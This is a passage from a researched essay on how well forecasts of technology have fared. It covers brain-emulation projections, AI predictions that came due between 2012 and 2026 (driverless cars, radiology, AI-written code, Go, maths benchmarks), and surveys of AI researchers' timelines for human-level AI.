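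The failures in this study are at least as informative, because they show what the wiring diagram leaves out. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump. In the model, it fired but could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the two cells communicate largely through gap junctions that the map omits. It activated the motor neuron once the researchers added a connection by hand. Smells also activated 68% of the model's neurons that store odour memories, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and the researchers had to weaken one class of synapse to lower this. Before that change, the simulated fly learned to avoid a smell even when the punishment signal came without the smell.

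### What the 2025 report projects

Zanichelli and colleagues published their report in 2025, before either fly walked. They call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention. The sphinx also fails their test, because nothing in a fly works like a worm.

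They think the main obstacle is a lack of data, especially recordings of living brains. By their count, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with enough detail to follow each cell. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's nervous system, 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, and a little over 1% of a mouse's, or about a million neurons. Most of these recordings take between 1 and 30 measurements a second, too slow to catch every pulse. Mapping a brain's wiring is easier in one important respect, because the animal is dead and the imaging can take as long as necessary.

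The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the worm to roughly $100 in young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. It also gives budget limits of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The table shows what each price would mean if every neuron cost the same.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1 each |
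|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The projected price would put both mammals within budget, but to reach $1 by 2030 the cost would have to halve every nine months. Between 1986 and 2025 it halved about every five years. Mammals' neurons are also larger and harder to trace than a young fish's. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that correcting a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Better software could remove most of that expense, and recent programs have cut some kinds of tracing error at least tenfold. A cheap human connectome would still not be an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of individual neurons across whole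 mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

*State of Brain Emulation Report* is more optimistic about animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish. Its *Press & Media* key findings describe faithful emulation of these brains as increasingly plausible, "potentially within the decade", for a few hundred million dollars at most. One of the report's five authors is Shiu, whose company would benefit if investors shared this view.

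This projection is more careful than Markram's and concerns brains hundreds of thousands of times smaller than ours, but it would still be difficult to score. "Within the decade" could mean by 2030 or by 2035, and "potentially" allows for almost any outcome. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that researchers have no standard way to judge an emulation, and want tests that include behaviour and responses to deliberate interference with the neurons. Researchers would need to agree on those tests before the deadline.

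## AI predictions that came due between 2012 and 2026

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using a neural network with many layers. Technology companies soon spent heavily on this approach, called deep learning, and people in and around the industry began to predict when it would achieve specific results. Many of those dates have passed. Some of the predicted results have still not arrived, and others came well ahead of schedule.

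In the table, "too early" means the result came later than the forecaster expected, and "too late" means it came sooner.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan will have several self-driving models ready to sell | 2013 | 2020 | No driverless model on sale | Too early |
| Ford will have a high-volume driverless car in a ride-hailing service | 2016 | 2021 | Ford never launched it | Too early |
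| Over a million Teslas will have full self-driving (Elon Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | About 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in December 2026 | Too early |
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Better at some tasks, with radiologists in short supply | Too early |
| AI will write 90% of code (Dario Amodei) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Over 80% at Amodei's own company in May 2026 | Too early |
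| Pace of AI progress in the *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the forecast pace | Too early |
| A program will beat the best Go players in "maybe ten years" (Rémi Coulom) | 2014 | About 2024 | March 2016 | Too late |
| Best score on the MATH benchmark will be 12.7% | 2021 | June 2022 | 50.3% | Too late |
| AI has a 2.3% or 8.6% chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | 2022 | End of 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 | Too late |
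| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems will be 14% | Late 2025 | End of 2026 | At least 33% | Too late |

These are well-known cases, and some are well known because they were wrong, so the six-to-four split doesn't show which error is more common.

### Driverless cars by 2020

Nissan announced in 2013 that it would have "multiple, commercially-viable" self-driving vehicles ready by 2020. Ford said in 2016 that it intended to put a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car, with no steering wheel or pedals, into a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a *Business Insider* claim that "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020" and a 2019 prediction by Musk, the head of Tesla, that "A year from now, we'll have over a million cars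 with full self-driving".

None of these companies met its date. Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, at the end of 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

But Waymo, which began as a Google project, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. The technology therefore arrived roughly on time in one sunny suburb with wide roads, but the "high-volume" part of the prediction came late. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. State records give a partial check on the company's figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*,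 reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, though the cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles.

If half a million rides a week counts as high volume, and another company's service can count toward Ford's target, the delay ratio is (2026 − 2016) ÷ (2021 − 2016) = 2. Driverless cars have not yet let people stop driving altogether. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, and Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so its cars cover roughly one in every 16,000 miles.

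Tesla is much further behind. It claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of just over 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's robotaxi fleet. Texas alone had 1,507 Teslas on its register of driverless vehicles in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but registered cars do not necessarily carry passengers.

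Musk's prediction expressly included the software for self-driving, so the approximately one million cars with self-driving equipment that Tesla had sold by 2020 did not fulfil it. The version of the software for ordinary Teslas is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk that includes a million robotaxis as one of its targets. The Austrian magazine *trend* reports, under the title *Tesla*, that his new date for autonomous driving is 2027.

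Where driverless cars run, they seem to be safer than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the gap is too wide to be explained by small biases in the method. California nevertheless banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 because the cars kept driving into construction zones.

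### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

Radiology seemed easy to automate. The images were already digital, hospitals had millions of them with doctors' reports attached, and neural networks had recently matched people at sorting photographs into categories. Hinton's main reason for his prediction was that a program could learn from more scans than any doctor would see in a lifetime.

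Both dates have passed, and hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than when Hinton spoke.

This growth came even though the same clinic was using more than 250 AI models. By 2025 American regulators had cleared over 700 AI products for radiology. Most do one job, such as measuring an organ, outlining a suspected tumour or moving an urgent scan to the front of the queue. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, a program sorted the scans by risk, and low-risk scans went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists still looked at every scan, but they did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. A few products do work alone on narrow tasks. One, which the European Union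 approved in 2022, reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and passes the rest to a doctor.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair account of his forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists, which may yet come true for most kinds of scan, but it doesn't excuse his advice to stop training radiologists. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped accepting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out around 2021, during a shortage.

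### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year. He expected programmers to keep their jobs at first, because someone would still have to decide what a program should do and how to fit it with other software. Herbert Simon had made a similar distinction in 1960 between what machines could do and which jobs people would keep.

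The forecast failed as a statement about all the world's code. That spring, the heads of Google and Microsoft, which both had strong reasons to use AI, said it was writing about 30% or less of their companies' code. Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was already writing 90% of the code within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote "over 80%" of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's software, so Amodei may have been using a looser measure.

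On the published figure, even Anthropic had not reached 90% after 14 months, so the delay ratio is at least 14 ÷ 6 = 2.3. The forecast clearly missed its date, but it should not be grouped with Simon's twenty-year forecast that machines would do any work a man can do. The share rose from almost nothing to four-fifths in about fifteen months, which few programmers in 2024 would have predicted.

A month after Amodei spoke, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research. In the story, an AI first codes better than the best human engineers in March 2027. The writers gave numbers for many of the early steps, and in early 2026 they graded the predictions due in 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the story's pace, and judged most of the other predictions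 to be on schedule.

*AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and 65% on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the *AI 2027* group helped to write, gives the best scores at the end of the year as 80.9% and 72.6%. The OSWorld forecast had come true by then, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast was still unmet six months after its target date.

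A pace of 65% corresponds to a delay ratio of 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.5, about the same as Turing's. If that pace held, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder would become 35, and the date would move from March 2027 to about March 2028. There is no particular reason to expect it to hold, because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, which the early steps barely test.

### Go, ten years early

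Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. A program that looks four turns ahead must examine about 3.9 billion positions in Go (250 × 250 × 250 × 250), compared with 1.5 million in chess. It is also very hard to write a rule for judging who is winning. After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

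By 2014 the best Go programs judged a position by playing thousands of partly random games from it and counting the wins. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone had used this method to beat a leading professional, but only with a four-stone head start. When a journalist asked Coulom how long it would take to win without one, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions.

In 2014, Coulom estimated that a program would need ten years to beat a top Go player, but it took two. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Coulom's delay ratio is (2016 − 2014) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

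AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but two neural networks guided its search. DeepMind trained the first to predict expert moves, using about 30 million positions from strong players' games. The second estimated each side's chance of winning. Together they let AlphaGo ignore most of the roughly 250 moves available on a typical turn, an ability similar to the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus had said digital computers lacked. Coulom had watched programs improve steadily with a method he had helped invent. His guess was sensible if that method had remained in use, but he had no way to predict when it would be replaced.

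Some predictions about Go were too cautious, but at least one was too optimistic. In 1997 a programmer bet John Tromp, a strong amateur player, $1,000 that a computer would beat him by the end of 2010. Tromp won the match and collected the $1,000.

### The MATH benchmark

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from competitions for American school students. The Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group helped create it, recalls someone calling it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any program.

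In August 2021 Steinhardt's group paid for a forecasting contest on MATH and three other benchmarks. The best program at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and just over 50% for 30 June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%.

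The forecasters gave probabilities as well as single figures, and they had considered a score as high as 50.3% very unlikely. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3% even by then.

The direction of this famous miss depended on Minerva's timing. Before the announcement the record was still about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been wrong for expecting too much. Scores on a benchmark like this can stay flat for a year and then jump when someone builds a large model and trains it on the right material, so a forecast for one particular day is partly a forecast of when a laboratory will publish. The forecast for 2025 is a better test because it is less sensitive to publication dates. It came true about three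 years early, with a delay ratio of roughly 0.2.

Forecasters did better after that shock. In *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023. The result was 69.6%, so this time their forecast was slightly too high. Steinhardt's forecast was also a little too high (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). He had listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them to reason step by step, and most of them happened.

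### A gold medal at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder competition, in which the world's best school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. In 2022 a research group ran a forecasting tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people whose earlier forecasts had been unusually accurate). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%.

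DeepMind's AI scored one point short of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

The participants also underestimated the scores on three other benchmarks, including MATH. Together, these misses are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single event with a 2.3% chance, which could have happened by chance.

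| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be the product of their probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the specialists. But the results were not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models caused all four. The superforecasters made one large mistake about that improvement, and it affected all four of their forecasts.

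Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before and to distrust exciting stories. This usually serves them well. Across all 38 questions the institute had scored, including those on nuclear weapons and energy, they were about as accurate as the specialists. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

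### Five problems out of fifteen

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI specialists, whose members were still too cautious at the end of 2025. Between 20 November and 20 December, they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark taken from programming competitions. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median specialist expected.

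The score is less impressive than it sounds, because the set had only 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved just one, but had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. With so few problems, luck matters a good deal. A model that would solve anywhere from 15% to 58% of such problems in the long run could plausibly get five out of 15. The panel's figure of 14% is just outside that range and was almost certainly too low, but one test of this size can't show that the panel was five years out more generally.

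People who follow the field more closely have also mispredicted it. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses predictions made that January about the length of software task that AI systems could complete half the time, which the forecaster thought clearly too conservative by early March. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed by the summer, though the case looked more ambiguous on a second look.

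### Test scores and jobs

These cases suggest that AI systems reach test scores sooner than people expect but replace human workers later than they expect.

Rare cases are probably the most important. A benchmark score is an average, so a model that fails one question in ten still gets 90%, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in a driver. If an awkward situation comes up once in a million miles, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it once in 77 years. Waymo's fleet, which drives 50 million miles a quarter, would meet it about every two days, and there are many such situations.

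Most of Waymo's troubles have been of this kind. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists problems with flooded streets, stopped school buses, a power cut and Fourth of July fireworks. The company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 to correct how they handled closed ramps and construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone south of San Francisco on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic the next day.

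In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell quotes this prediction, along with Marvin Minsky's phrase "easy things are hard", which means that what people do without thinking is often the hardest thing to program. For example, a driver who sees a row of orange cones understands in less than a second that the road is closed. Examinations don't test such skills because every candidate has them, so a machine's high mark is little evidence that it has them too.

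Replacing a person with software also changes who is responsible for errors. If a program marks a suspicious spot on a scan and a radiologist signs the report, the radiologist is responsible for it. If the hospital removes the radiologist, the hospital or the software company becomes responsible for every missed tumour. Responsibility shifts in the same way when a carmaker removes the steering wheel. A company can therefore sell an assistant long before it would risk selling a replacement, even if both contain the same software.

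Regulators can also stop a service that is safe on average. California banned Waymo from freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, for the second time that year. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Tesla has a different problem, because American rules require a brake pedal and its Cybercab has none. Manufacturers can apply for permission to put up to 2,500 such cars on the road, but according to *trend*, Tesla did not apply and instead certified that the car met the rules. Federal officials opened an investigation the day after the Cybercab launched.

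Finally, a job is usually a bundle of tasks, and automating one of them leaves the others. If a task takes a share *s* of someone's working time and AI takes over a fraction *a* of it, the work that person can get through rises to

1 ÷ (1 − *s* × *a*)

times what it was. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. The rest went on such things as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. A perfect image reader would therefore let each of them do at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.6 times as much. That could in principle have cut the number of jobs by about a third, but doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper, and they did.

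Benchmark scores have often matched or fallen short of forecasts. In Steinhardt's first contest, programs improved more slowly than expected at recognising images altered to fool them. Scores on MATH in 2023 and on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were below the median forecast. Epoch AI's article covers 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for five benchmarks were close on two, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. Forecasters seem to underestimate benchmark progress mainly when they are sceptical or have recently failed to predict a jump in scores.

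Revenue is an exception to the other half of the pattern. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Customers would not pay that much for AI that only did well on tests, but revenue can grow without anyone losing a job if people buy AI to help with their work, as the hospitals did.

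Anything that requires construction, contracts or permission also seems liable to be late. The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI's performance on tests overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The specialists' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the result was 0.01 million. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, predicted the first $1 billion training run at least a year too early.

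The comparison itself is also flawed. Most of the forecasts that were too early came from company heads and famous scientists speaking in public, several of whom had something to sell, while most of those that were too late came from people answering a survey or competing for accuracy. The pattern might therefore reflect who made the predictions more than what they were about. To separate these effects, the same people would have to forecast both kinds of result. The institute's panel has begun to do this, forecasting both test scores and the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who will have a year's experience or less. That share was 15% in 2023 and is now 7%, and the median specialist expects it to stay about there until 2040.

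## What studies of many predictions found

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to judge AI predictions in bulk. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute in California had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which here meant a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

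### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong reduced each timeline prediction to a single year to compare them. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a forecaster named the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median date. If someone predicted only a machine slightly below or far above human level, he used that date unchanged.

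This procedure leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. It reduces I. J. Good's range of about 1972 to 1989 to the single year 1980. In 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. That forecast becomes 1982 if read as a range or 2000 if read as a deadline. Armstrong had to make judgement calls about such phrases, and neither year shows that Good was far from certain.

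The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so many of the forecasters must be wrong by decades, whichever date proves right.

Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted dates to test two popular suspicions. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Dates spread evenly over half a century would give about the same share, so these predictions don't support the suspicion.

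The predictions clustered somewhat around twenty years ahead, but most fell outside that range. Predictors are also suspected of favoring that distance because it is near enough to sound important and too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) that it classed as non-expert. If the predictions had been spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would have fallen in that ten-year band.

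Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of an advantage, because their predictions looked so much like those of non-experts. They also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest, and took this as a sign that newer predictions had the same faults. But a prediction can't count as a failure until its date has passed, so predictions of a long wait were bound to be rare among the 15.

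### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on an error, as they later agreed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to exactly 62 predictions, the number of supposed experts, so someone had apparently taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them.

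The "experts" therefore included the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach, while the "non-experts" included the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. Five people, including Good, Kurzweil and Moravec, were in both groups.

Grace, who worked at the research project AI Impacts, had no time to reclassify everyone. Armstrong instead regrouped an edited version of the data by the kind of work the forecasters did. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly the same thing as human-level AI.

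| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that AGI would arrive in 10 to 25 years. This doesn't show that they knew more, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Armstrong also warned that the data were very sparse.

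The predictions in the regrouped data still clustered around twenty years, but less tightly. The band containing 36% of all predictions widened from ten years in the original data to fifteen in the regrouped data. Among the other AI researchers, 27% of the predictions fell in those fifteen years and 50% in the remaining sixty of the first 75 years, so each year inside the band had, on average, about twice as many predictions as each of those sixty.

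This need not be a bias. Someone who saw that human-level AI was not imminent, but expected to live to see it, might reasonably have picked a date in that range. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds little evidence that a bias is responsible.

### Whose predictions were in the collection

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 forecasts from the same collection came from three sources, a problem that regrouping could not fix. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gives 29 for everyone else, but that would make 75 forecasts. The figure should probably be 19, which fits both the total of 65 and the 70% share.

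About a third of the collection therefore came from one set of interviews, and the people who assembled it belonged to the same circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser thinks a search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates. He found several suitable forecasts that were missing from the collection.

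The collection also has only eight forecasts old enough to check, five by the earliest AI scientists and three from 1971 to 1992. That is little evidence for the saying that AI has always been twenty years away, though the saying may be true of what people said in public.

AI Impacts tried to estimate how much selection effects shift predicted dates. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and people who expect an early date are more likely to announce it. AI Impacts guessed that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do, and that asking an optimistic group instead of a typical one moves the median about two decades earlier. These guesses are rough, but a two-decade bias would be as long as the twenty-year wait.

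The forecasters also didn't all have the same event in mind. Kruel asked the AI researchers Pei Wang and Nils Nilsson about machines "roughly as good as humans". According to AI Impacts, Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on much the same principles as a person, even if it behaves differently. Nilsson instead answered when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Their answers would not have revealed this difference if Kruel had asked only for a year.

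### Surveys since 1972

A survey reduces one kind of selection effect because it includes people who would never have volunteered a date. In the earliest known survey, which Donald Michie of Edinburgh published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with "intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were.

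If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over its thirty-year range, the median respondent expected to wait about 42 years, until 2014. That was too early, but much later than Simon's and Minsky's famous dates. The largest group was also the most pessimistic. It expected to wait more than fifty years, until after 2022, and was right on any strict definition of human-level AI. Yet under Armstrong's rules, a survey like this counts as a single prediction.

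Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005, but many followed. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted 19 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). AI Impacts has run the longest series, asking researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the dates by which respondents collectively thought such AI had a 50% chance of existing.

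| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait was about as long in 2016 as in 1972, although the questions were not identical. It fell by more than half over the next eight years.

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 12 years closer. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between those two surveys, but AI Impacts also changed whom it asked. According to its *FAQ*, it invited researchers from two publication venues before 2023 and from six afterwards. This could matter, because Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected to wait about half as long as those with first degrees from North America. Inviting a wider group is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since the date moved another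 five years closer in 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gives a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, but also a 10% chance that it arrives by 2027.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 289 researchers about a slightly easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers' combined forecast was 2060. They were much more optimistic about nearer milestones than researchers had been in 2016. They gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 forecast was 2059.

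They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and got 49 comparable answers. This group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years in 2016 to 57 in 2019. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. This was apparently the first time anyone had asked the same people the question twice, whereas the other surveys compare different people.

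AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and used 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. The respondents answered before AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and before it wrote most of Anthropic's code.

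### How the question changes the answer

Other respondents in the same survey predicted when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

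*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks because it also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses them. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of an exam question when they read "task" and of a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation".

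The occupation date has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the earlier task date far more widely, and combined the two dates in a single estimate to avoid this imbalance.

The wording of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some people in how many years they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. It asks others how likely they think it is within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. Consistent forecasters would give matching answers to both versions. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that people who answered in years gave a 50% chance within 29 years, while those who answered in probabilities gave a 50% chance within 46. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift in forecasts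 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The trend across surveys is easier to trust than any one date, as long as each survey mixes the two versions in similar proportions.

Survey teams also have to combine the answers, which they do by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The result depends on the type of average. If three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%. When Zhang and colleagues applied a method based on medians to the 2016 data, the date moved from 2061 to 2058. The fitted curves always reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent someone who thinks that the machine may never arrive.

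### A later date in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the institute's regular panel said in April and May 2026. It uses an unusually exact definition of AGI, which is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

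The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. It would be easy to report that experts expect AGI by 2050, but the date assumes that AGI arrives at all this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough overall chance:

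| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
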